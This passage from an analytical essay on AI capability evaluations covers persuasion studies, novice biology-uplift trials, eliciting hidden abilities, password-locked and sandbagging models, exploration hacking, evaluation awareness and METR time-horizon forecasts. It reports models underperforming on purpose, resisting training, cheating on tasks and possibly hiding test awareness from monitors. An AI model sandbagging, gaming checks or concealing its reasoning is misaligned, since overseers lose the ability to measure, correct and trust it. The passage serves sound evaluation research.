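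By the end of 2026, METR's finding that agents were weak at stealth was too old to establish whether the newest models were also weak at it. Developers would need to run new tests, train the models in concealment for those tests, and record what each model did as well as its final score.

### Persuasion

A model that can't hack into a system might still persuade people to give it access. Karnofsky worries that an AI system acting on its own could manipulate a company's employees into bypassing its security, and that whoever controls a persuasive model could turn money or computing power into political power. He proposes measuring cost-effectiveness, for example the number of votes changed per dollar. Evaluators would challenge experts in persuasion to beat the best existing methods with an AI system's help.

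The largest recent experiments come close to that design. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with a person or an AI model, without being told which, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of people who had chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

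The human debaters had considerable advantages. They included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some returned for a second study after practising against the AI that had beaten them. They could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points |
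|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

In the first two studies, no individual human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI average. In the fourth study, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by about 21 pence per person, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

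The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word message, while the AI replied almost at once with an average of 294 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People mostly could not tell which claims were wrong.

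A small model may still be persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises earlier large experiments in which how many facts the messages contained affected persuasion more than the model's size or how far it tailored the messages to the reader. Evaluators should therefore test even small models with a prompt that asks for plenty of facts.

Winning these contests is a long way from gaining power. The participants had agreed to a conversation and were paid for their time, whereas a real persuader first has to get someone's attention. The participants also had little to lose by changing their minds and no adviser to warn them. The AI's effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

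Among people who at first opposed the position being argued, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. A minister asked to give an AI system control of a weapons network would be in a very different position, with advisers, rivals and legal duties, and would need other officials to agree. Even a large shift in average opinion is weak evidence of whether a model could overcome those obstacles. The studies don't rule it out, though, because a plan might require persuading only a few people, a model could talk to them every day for months, and the effects of repeated conversations are still unknown.

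So the simplest inability claim, that models persuade no better than people do, no longer holds for text conversations. To claim that a model couldn't gain power through persuasion, a developer would need a test in which people had good reason to refuse. Such a test would be easier to run on volunteers than on government ministers. Evaluators could give volunteers a harmless password and a sum of money that they would lose by revealing it, and warn them that an AI would try to get it. The test could run for several weeks, and volunteers could consult a colleague. A model that never got the password, even with expert prompting and many attempts, would have failed at something closer to what a takeover requires.

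In November 2025 DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro was not significantly better at manipulation than its predecessors and remained below the company's alert threshold. That threshold concerns manipulation that leads to severe, large-scale harm, so a model could beat champion debaters and still fall below it.

### Help with weapons

The danger with weapons usually comes from a person misusing a model. If a model could advise a novice as well as a human expert could, many more people would be able to attempt an attack. An AI system might also threaten to use such a weapon to gain control.

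Developers have relied heavily on written tests, in which a model answers questions about biology or chemistry. DeepMind describes the knowledge in its multiple-choice tests as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm, so evaluators learn more from a low score than from a high one. Leading models already outperform experts on several such tests.

Written tests can also measure how much a model helps a person. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices doing biology tasks on a computer with and without language models. Access to the models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. If laboratory work followed the same pattern, novices with a model would be far more dangerous than novices with a search engine.

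Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, participants attempted harmless tasks chosen to resemble the laboratory work of concern. They received objectives but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

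Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), so the trial found no sign that the models helped novices finish. But people with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and on one task they succeeded about six days sooner. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest hindrance and a large benefit.

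The trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect, because so few people finished. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to complete the sequence. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. Suppose a developer initially thought it equally likely that the models doubled the odds or had no effect. If a trial like this raises a false alarm 5% of the time, a finding of no significant difference should lower the developer's estimate of the chance of a doubling from 50% to about 40%.

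The low completion rate is somewhat more reassuring by itself. At 95% confidence, four successes out of 77 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 11.5%, slightly above the 10% that Karnofsky gave as an example of a substantial chance of success with a weapon. The two figures measure different things, though. His nonexpert has six months, while the participants had eight weeks of four-hour sessions and could not study at home. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and could do the tasks separately, whereas an attacker would have to find the equipment and fit all the stages together.

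Hong and colleagues suggest that the models helped so much less in the laboratory than on paper partly because experts write the questions in written tests, using terms that a novice might not know to use. A novice may also fail to recognise a wrong answer, and some skills are easier to learn by watching. Both the group with models and the group without them named YouTube as their most helpful resource. During the trial, people with models lost some confidence that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

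The trial doesn't show whether the models lacked the necessary knowledge or the novices failed to get it out of them. Two in five people in the model group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. People who used the models more did no better on the task the researchers checked, but that doesn't show how well someone well trained in using them could have done. Attackers may be more determined than paid students, and a later scaffold could do some of the prompting for them.

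It would help to give some participants a remote human expert instead of a model, as Karnofsky suggests. If they succeeded and the participants with models failed, the models would be worse advisers than an expert. If both groups failed, advice would not be the main obstacle, and even a much better model might make little difference.

Trials like this resemble the real danger much more closely than written tests do, but they are slow. This one ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, by which time the companies had released newer models. DeepMind faced the same delay when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro, because the preliminary laboratory results it considered came from a trial of the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is sensible to give the cheap written tests to every model and save laboratory trials for the models that pass them, as in METR's template for small developers. For the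 models that pass, developers can't rely on a trial of a weaker predecessor.

Developers should also be careful about changing what counts as a worrying result. An earlier DeepMind model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, reached the company's alert threshold for these weapons, and DeepMind at first could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level. DeepMind then revised its framework to focus more directly on real-world harm, and Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold under the new version. The new threshold may well be better, but the newer model did at least as well on the company's biology tests, so the different result doesn't show that the danger fell. DeepMind kept its protections in place as a precaution.

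### Where a claim of inability remained credible in late 2026

| Capability | Evidence | Credible claim for the leading models? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering for AI research | Kirgis and colleagues: agents completed all the engineering in two projects | No |
| Original AI research without people | Kirgis and colleagues: authors rejected both papers | Yes, for the models tested; the strongest models need new tests |
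| Concealing sabotage | Google DeepMind: Gemini 3 Pro passed one of four stealth tests in 2025 | Not from these scores; new tests could support a claim limited to a stated level of oversight |
| Persuading strangers by text | Hackenburg and colleagues: AI models beat elite debaters and canvassers | No |
| Persuading powerful people to give up control | No direct test among these studies | Plausible, but untested |
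| Helping novices make weapons | Hong and colleagues: no significant benefit from mid-2025 models, in a small trial | Not from this trial; a larger one with current models could support it |

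## Making sure that a failed test shows inability

A model can fail a test that it is able to pass. The evaluators may have given it a poor scaffold or too little time, or the model may have been sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Better tools correct the evaluators' mistakes, but a model can still sandbag with them. Further training on the task helps with both problems, though many evaluators can't arrange it.

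*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. To test a model's French, evaluators could reasonably ask it to translate like a professional. They could not include a French–English dictionary, because the prompt would then supply the ability. This definition leaves out abilities that appear only after a little more training. An inability argument has to cover those too if anyone outside the company might get the model's weights.

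### The elicitation procedure

| Step | Error it catches | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test a version that doesn't refuse | Mistaking a refusal for inability | Making and containing a more dangerous model |
| 2. Try several scaffolds and prompts | Poor tools or instructions | Skilled engineers' time |
| 3. Raise the computing budget until scores level off | Stopping the model too early | Bills that grow with every increase |
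| 4. Train the model on the task | Ability that prompting missed, including ability the model was hiding | Good demonstrations, computing and permission to train the model |
| 5. Read the failed attempts | Broken tasks and scoring mistakes | Experts' time |

The way refusals are scored can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI has a set of 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical laboratory knowledge needed for biological weapons, with a threshold of 80%. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 65% when refusals counted as wrong and 83.8% when they counted as correct. Counting every refusal as correct probably overstates the model's ability, but when the aim is to show inability, overstating ability is safer than understating it.

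This correction doesn't work for long tasks, because a refusal at the first step gives no information about the later ones. For these tasks, evaluators need a version of the model that doesn't refuse. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI provided such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol. These versions need strict containment. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were running with reduced refusals.

OpenAI also gave METR a guide to setting up the model in Codex, the company's own agent software. Evaluators should try the developer's scaffold as well as others, since the developer may have trained the model to work with it.

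To find out whether a larger budget would help, evaluators can keep doubling the budget until the score stops rising. If the first runs cost $100 each, five doublings bring the cost to $3,200 a run, and ten runs at every level cost $63,000 in total. If the score stays at zero, they should check whether the model reaches more milestones as the budget grows.

There are two main ways to train a model on a task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, only a way to score attempts, but a model can resist it more easily.

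Evaluators should read some failed attempts after the first few runs, before they spend a large budget on a broken task. A competent person should also complete each task with the tools the model will have, because failing an impossible task is no evidence of inability. If the task works and the model has good tools, enough time and relevant training, but still loses track of its plan in run after run, the evaluators have probably found a real limit. If they scored any runs as failures because the model cheated, they need to check those runs too.

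### Recovering abilities that researchers had hidden

To learn whether training brings out hidden ability, researchers need models whose real ability they know. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by "password-locking" them. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. The tasks included programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining what was wrong with code.

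On tasks with long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because each demonstration contains little information. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

Poor demonstrations worked much less well, however many the researchers used. Locked models trained on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, outperformed it but often stayed far below their real ability. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

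Demonstrations will become a bigger problem if models become more capable than the people who write the demonstrations. This is another reason to choose proxy tasks that are much easier than takeover. An engineer can show a model how to keep a server running for a week, but nobody can demonstrate a takeover well.

Reinforcement learning also recovered much of the hidden ability if the locked model sometimes succeeded on its own. It worked poorly in mathematics because the locked model imitated a weak model that was very bad at it, so there were few successes to reinforce.

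Undoing a lock may be easier than undoing real sandbagging, because the researchers added the lock to a finished model. In a small experiment with artificial tasks, models trained from the start to hide their ability needed two to four times as much data to unlock.

### An auditing game

Researchers also wanted to know whether evaluators could recognise sandbagging without being told where to look. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) notes that van der Weij and colleagues (2024) and others had already found that models could lower their performance to match weaker systems. The paper, most of whose authors work at AISI, describes a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless given a password, and gave some of the models distracting habits, such as overusing double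 negatives. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models.

| Model | Was it sandbagging? | Blue team's estimate, first phase | Blue team's estimate, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
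| Cedar | Yes, on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its estimates because the rules rewarded confident answers, but that doesn't explain why the team trusted Cedar.

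The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a real weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. Honest models often looked suspicious. An AI reviewer took Baobab's score of 49.9% on one test as a possible sign of sandbagging because it was so close to half. Yew was a copy of the small model the blue team used as its trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team had expected a more capable model, so Yew's ordinary mistakes made the team suspicious.

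Prompting was no more reliable. The blue team tried sixteen system prompts, including one with Bible verses, in addition to standard methods, and some honest models improved more than Cedar did. A detector trained to recognise signs of deception in the models' internal activity picked out Cedar, but the double negatives also set it off, and the blue team didn't trust it enough to rely on it.

Training worked much better. For each test, the blue team trained a model repeatedly on one correct answer from a stronger model. This restored all of Cedar's hidden performance. The team ran out of time before it could try the method on tasks that involved tools, so it did not detect Oak's hidden performance. Later analysis showed that training on a single demonstration would have raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points.

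Training on other tasks helped with Cedar, which held back broadly, but not with Oak, which needed a demonstration from the task being tested. Training the models only to stop refusing didn't raise either sandbagging model's score, so testing a version without refusals can't replace training on the task.

Training sometimes raised honest models' scores too, which made it hard to tell which models had been sandbagging. But evaluators don't need to know this to argue that a model is unable to do a task, because if training raises its score, the developer has to use the higher score, whatever caused the lower one. Evaluators only need to check that the model didn't get the higher score by copying answers from the demonstration. In the game's noughts-and-crosses test, the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every time by copying the moves it had seen. Testing on fresh problems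 prevents this.

Taylor and colleagues caution that both sandbagging models came from the same original model and that most of the tests had clear right answers. A model that developed its own reasons for hiding an ability might also be harder to unlock than one researchers trained to respond to a password.

### Models that resist reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a success only if the model produces one. In a common version of the method, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the training strengthens whatever led to above-average scores. If every attempt fails, no attempt is above average and the model learns nothing. The chance that a group of *N* independent attempts contains at least one success is

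$$1-(1-q)^N$$

where *q* is the chance of success on each attempt. With 16 attempts, a model that succeeds one time in ten will produce a success in about 81% of groups. A model that holds back so consistently that it succeeds one time in a thousand will do so in only about 1.6% of them.

A model could keep its ability hidden through exploration hacking, which Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, define as strategically changing what it tries during reinforcement learning to influence the result. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, to write subtly faulty code whenever a task mentioned a software package that evaluators commonly use for safety tests. The model's code passed about 65% of the checks normally and about 20% when the task mentioned the package.

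The model resisted reinforcement learning better when it had been trained to underperform for longer. After 40 steps of that training, reinforcement learning raised its low score to two or three times the starting level, but after 180 steps, reinforcement learning made little difference. Another version of the model became less accurate on biology questions marked as part of an evaluation during reinforcement learning, although the training rewarded accuracy. It improved on unmarked questions at the same time, so the training was working.

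How a model underperformed also mattered. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of one model, which had learned to give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, from 25% (chance) to over 50%. It didn't raise the accuracy of another model, which had learned to pick the shortest answer, even though that model followed its rule only about 80% of the time, compared with 95% for the first model.

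Supervised fine-tuning removed the resistance quickly. Ten steps of training on good demonstrations raised the biology model's accuracy on marked questions from 80% to 98%, and the coding model recovered within about 100 steps. The coding model's demonstrations came from a smaller model, but Jang and colleagues kept only the good ones. This may explain why they worked better than the answers used in the 2024 experiments, which were often wrong. A developer that can obtain demonstrations should therefore not rely on reinforcement learning alone to argue that a model is incapable.

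Jang and colleagues also found two warning signs. An AI monitor that saw only the model's code and a short justification could usually tell the model apart from smaller ones that really couldn't do the tasks. Small random changes to the model's weights also briefly raised the score it was hiding while lowering its normal score. The monitor may have succeeded where the blue team's reading of Cedar failed because the coding model had learned to make deliberate mistakes, while Cedar had learned to copy a weaker model's natural ones.

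Researchers can sometimes recover a hidden ability without any training. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) reports experiments on three open models with 7–8 billion parameters. In one method, the researchers gave a model a password, saved part of the resulting internal state, and inserted it while the model was working without the password. The ability returned in the cases where their theory predicted it would. An evaluator couldn't use this method without knowing the password, and a model that sandbagged on its own might not have one.

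### Whether models hold back without being trained to

All these models underperformed because researchers had trained them to. The experiments help identify which methods overcome sandbagging, but they can't show how often models sandbag without such training.

There is a little evidence on whether models deliberately underperform. Jang and colleagues found that frontier models sometimes reasoned about holding back during training if they knew enough about their situation, and did so more often when they had found the information themselves. The models were better at planning to hold back than at doing it. In 2025, METR used another AI model to review the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, and this review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically.

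*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a more direct test. The researchers tell the model Kimi K2.6 in a prompt that a high score on a dangerous-capability evaluation would lead its developers to modify it, so it should secretly underperform. They also train the model on invented documents to influence its beliefs about oversight. They count an answer as sandbagging only if it is wrong and an AI judge concludes from the model's reasoning that the error was deliberate. This rule limits false alarms but would miss sandbagging by a model that never wrote down its intention. And because the researchers suggest underperforming in the prompt, the test can't show whether the model would do so unprompted.

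### Evaluation awareness

To sandbag only on tests, a model must recognise them. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, and researchers usually measure it by counting how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run.

In June 2026, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Perhaps Sol was worse at recognising tests, which would make its results more trustworthy. Or it may have recognised them without mentioning it, in which case evaluators had lost one of their main warning signs.

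Other evidence makes the reassuring explanation hard to accept. METR saw Sol show substantial situational awareness and reason about the test environment. OpenAI measured what it calls metagaming, which is broader than evaluation awareness and covers any reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. Sol did this slightly more than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's tests. OpenAI and Apollo may have reached different results because they used different tests and counted different remarks.

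There is only weak evidence that Sol could hide its awareness of being tested on purpose. When OpenAI told models to change how they wrote their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words, Sol complied in only 1.3% of cases where the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. A model might also stop mentioning tests without intending to hide anything, because training had made its reasoning shorter.

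For an inability argument, evaluation awareness matters only if it lowers the score. Evaluators can check this by giving a model the same task twice, once as an obvious test and once disguised as ordinary work. In the disguised version, the server task could be one item in a long list of routine maintenance jobs, with no mention of the software that safety evaluators use. If the model did clearly better in that version, it was probably holding back in the obvious test. Equal scores would be less conclusive, because the model might have recognized both versions as tests.

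OpenAI makes tests more realistic by taking real conversations with an earlier model and having the new model write the next reply. Sol showed almost no metagaming in this setting. The method is better for studying everyday behaviour than dangerous abilities, though, since few ordinary conversations would require a model to attack a network or copy itself.

### What outside evaluators have to take on trust

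An outside evaluator usually sees the finished model but not how the developer trained it. This matters because a model's written reasoning is good evidence against sandbagging only if the developer hasn't trained the model to make that reasoning look harmless. The evaluator may also not know whether the developer has a better scaffold or has seen higher scores in its own tests.

For GPT-5, METR therefore gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" to confirm. METR says the answers made it more confident that its capability measurements and its review of the model's reasoning weren't misleading, but it did not verify the answers independently. Readers can't fully judge the assurances either, because METR removed some details and the exact wording from its published report. METR's Sato says the removals didn't affect its conclusions.

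OpenAI provided more for GPT-5.6 Sol, giving METR the model's unedited reasoning and updated answers to a questionnaire about risks as well as the version without refusals. METR also credited OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, since such training adds to the pressure on a model to conceal its intentions. But METR said that this kind of evaluation could not establish whether training was making models better at evading OpenAI's monitoring, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems. METR also advised the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

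Assurances are still useful because giving them makes a company check facts it might otherwise have assumed, and they leave a record if an answer turns out to be false. But a developer that uses them in an inability argument should list each one as a separate premise and say who, if anyone, has checked it. An evaluator with access to training records could check some of them directly.

### Proving a negative

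However thoroughly evaluators test a model, somebody may later find a better way to use it. OpenAI describes its capability evaluations as a lower bound, because more prompting or training, longer runs or different scaffolds might bring out more capability. Greenblatt and colleagues note that an undiscovered prompt might reveal an ability the model seemed to lack. Taken literally, this objection would invalidate every inability argument, even one about GPT-2.

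A more practical standard is what a realistic actor could get the model to do, plus a margin for later improvements. This depends partly on who can train the model. If the weights are secure, outsiders can write prompts, build scaffolds and use any training service the developer sells. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can train the model however they like, and the evaluators have to do the same.

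A good red team with plenty of demonstrations and a version of the model that doesn't refuse has probably got more out of the model than a novice with $1,000 could. It may not have matched what a state could do with its own AI researchers and several years of work. The number of users also matters. If 100,000 people each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a much better method, at least one of them would almost certainly find it and could publish it. Evaluators should therefore consider the best method likely to become public before the next test, rather than what a typical attacker would invent.

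This standard doesn't solve the problem of sandbagging. In a takeover attempt, the model itself could use a hidden ability without anyone finding the right prompt, and a margin for outsiders' discoveries wouldn't cover this risk. The developer also needs evidence that its elicitation would have exposed a model that was hiding the ability.

Evaluators can collect some evidence that a failed test shows inability by testing the elicitation procedure. They can train copies of the model to hide an ability it is known to have, then ask a separate team to recover it. If the team fails, the model's failures on the real tests are weak evidence of inability.

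A strong claim would require many such trials. In the earlier Bayes example, a test could miss no more than about 2% of dangerous models to lower the chance of danger from 5% to 0.1%. To show a miss rate that low with 95% confidence, the team would have to recover the ability in about 149 independent trials without a failure. Taylor and colleagues had ten models across their practice and final games, four of them sandbagging, and say that this was too few to estimate a detection rate. Even 149 successes would show a low miss rate only for the kinds of hiding that the team had thought to create.

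## Calculating the margin and the date of the next test

Even when evaluators have elicited a model well, it may fail a handful of attempts through bad luck. If its true success rate is *q*, the chance that it fails *n* independent attempts in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The highest success rate that *n* straight failures leave open, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

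If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, evaluators can say with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 26%. With 100 failures and no successes, that limit falls to about 3%. Getting it below 1% takes 299 failures and no successes. At $168 each, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardened network, those attempts would cost about $50,000.

Testing a model many times on one task reveals little about how it would do on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An evaluator who picked a task that GPT-5 always fails could run it a thousand times and wrongly conclude that the model could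 not do tasks of that length. Spending the same money on more tasks is usually better. A model that fails repeatedly at each of ten tasks drawn at random from a larger set may still be able to do up to about 26% of the set.

### Measuring GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

A time horizon pools the results of many tasks, so it depends less on any single task. In November 2025, METR used a time horizon to estimate the margin between OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and METR's two precursors to takeover, a tenfold research speed-up and rogue replication.

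METR tested the model on 170 tasks. Ninety came from HCAST, a set of 189 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, AI research and general reasoning. The others came from RE-Bench and from a set of short software tasks that help to place models from before 2023. It then fitted its usual logistic curve, which has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the time a person needs, and *h* and β are the 50% horizon and the steepness of the curve, as before.

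The 50% horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The 80% horizon was about 30 minutes, with an interval from 9 to 80 minutes. METR considered this a normal step up from GPT-5.

Together, the two horizons imply a β of about 0.8. On that curve, the model would complete about 16% of tasks that take a person 20 hours. METR (2026) notes that some work is worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or more. The curve reaches that rate only for tasks that take a person a minute or two. Both figures extrapolate beyond the range that the tests measured well. Even so, a plan that allows many attempts could succeed with tasks much longer than the 50% horizon, and one that allows no mistakes might fail at much shorter tasks.

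METR also gave the model two projects that it thought would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. One was a program that tells people when and where to go stargazing, and the other was a text-based adventure game. All ten attempts failed, five at each project, although six of them used an earlier version of the model. If the true success rate were 16%, all ten attempts would fail about 17% of the time. So the failures are compatible with the curve and don't show that the model was unable to do such projects.

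### How firm the estimate was

METR checked how much its estimate depended on the choices it had made.

| Choice | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2 h 42 min |
| Leave out seven tasks that seemed faulty | 3 h 28 min |
| Count cheating as success | 3 h 50 min |
| Do both | 5 h 15 min |
| Use OpenAI's Codex scaffold, on slightly different tasks | Under 1 hour |

The token budget probably made little difference. METR let the model use up to 32 million tokens per attempt, more than in any of its earlier evaluations, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. The scaffold mattered more, but METR's own did better than Codex, the scaffold from the model's developer, OpenAI. METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for a different way of working.

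The faulty tasks either required tools the agent didn't have or had ambiguous instructions. METR found them by reading failed runs, so leaving them out could only raise the score. Doing so raised GPT-5's horizon by the same proportion, about 28%, so the growth from one model to the next stayed the same.

An AI monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs for cheating, and METR's staff confirmed that the model had cheated in 14 of them and marked those as failures. This lowered the estimated horizon by about an hour and cut the upper end of the confidence interval from 10 hours to 6. Although METR considered all 14 cases unambiguous, an estimate that moves this much when a few scores change is too imprecise to support a claim with a narrow margin.

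With both corrections, the interval ran from 2 hours to 17.4 hours. METR thought this was still far from concerning.

To see whether its tasks could measure a much better model, METR built an imaginary agent that matched the best result any model had achieved on each task. This agent had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. The tasks therefore left plenty of room to measure models better than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but much less room above the level METR projected for the following spring.

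### Projecting six months ahead

METR had expressed the margin differently when it assessed GPT-5 three months earlier. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, METR thought its reassuring conclusions would probably still hold after one more improvement as large as the step from o3 to GPT-5. That step had raised the 50% horizon from about 1 hour 30 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes. The same proportional increase again would raise it to about 3 hours 20 minutes.

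A margin of this kind has no date attached. It says that the conclusions hold until models improve by a certain amount, but a developer can't put that in a calendar. METR later said that it would rather define such margins by inputs, such as time or computing power. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it therefore projected six months ahead:

1. It redrew its data at random many times, a method called bootstrapping. Each redraw gave one plausible horizon for the model and one plausible growth rate for OpenAI's models.
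2. It projected each of these forward, starting the clock 60 days early in case OpenAI had used an equally capable model internally before the release.
3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile, which is the value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded.

The projected horizon was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed that most other reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours, and it adopted 20 hours as its upper limit. It had chosen the 60-day figure before OpenAI told it anything about the real gap. METR reports that confidential information it received later supported the 20-hour limit, but readers can't check this.

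The limit was less generous than it looks, because scoring a few runs differently could move METR's projection past it. If the projection rises in proportion to the starting horizon, leaving out the faulty tasks raises it from 13 hours 25 minutes to about 17 hours, which is still within the limit. Also counting cheating as success raises it to about 26 hours, which is over the limit. That last figure is probably too high, because much of the cheating would not have helped in a real attempt.

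All of this assumed the trend would continue. A breakthrough in training methods or an unusually large increase in computing power could have broken it. METR had also been making such forecasts for only about eight months.

### Why 20 hours seemed too weak

METR argued that a model with a 20-hour horizon would still be very unlikely to have either precursor. Such a model would fail more than half the time at projects like rebuilding an old Flash game by playing it, or setting up a language model so that it keeps running when hardware fails. Its 80% horizon would probably be about a quarter as long, or roughly five hours.

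Benchmarks had also made agents look more useful than they were. In early 2025, when models already had time horizons of about an hour, METR found that experienced open-source programmers worked little or no faster with AI tools, even on short tasks. Rogue replication would require a model to do far more complicated work, far more reliably, while fraud investigators and police tried to stop it.

These were good reasons in November 2025, but the one about usefulness has weakened since. A year later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but stressed that this share was very uncertain. A twofold speedup is far below tenfold, but it is more than "little or no"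 benefit.

The argument about failure rates is also weaker for replication than for research. A company that uses an agent needs it to succeed most of the time. Copies of a model trying to establish themselves on rented computers could fail repeatedly and still succeed, as long as the failures didn't get every copy caught.

### The lead-time formula

The lead time is the time left before a model reaches a threshold. If the horizon is *H*₀ now and doubles every *d* months, it will be *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months. Setting this equal to the threshold *H*\* and solving for *t* gives

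$$t = d \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{H^*}{H_0}\right)$$

METR's work on GPT-5 suggests 40 hours for *H*\*, as an initial guess at a warning level for the two precursors rather than a measured boundary. An informal argument for this figure is that hardly anyone could start a viable company with a plan that took only a week's work, so a model limited to week-long projects would probably struggle to support itself while evading shutdown. The argument is rough, since a model has advantages that a founder lacks, such as the ability to run many copies at once.

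The table gives the number of months until a model reaches 40 hours.

| Present 50% horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 hours (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) | 27 | 16 | 11 |
| 5 h 50 min (upper end of its interval) | 19 | 11 | 8 |
| 12 hours | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 16 hours | 9 | 5 | 4 |

Because the formula uses a logarithm, errors in the threshold have a fairly small effect on the lead time. If the true danger level is 20 hours rather than 40, the lead time shrinks by one doubling time, which is four months in the middle column. A twofold error in the present horizon has the same effect. METR averages its human completion times with the geometric mean, which gives less weight to slow people. An ordinary average would raise the typical time by about 25%, which would shorten the lead time by about a third of a doubling time.

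Errors in the doubling time are more serious, because they affect every doubling. In the first row, they change the answer from 11 months to 27.

### Choosing a doubling time

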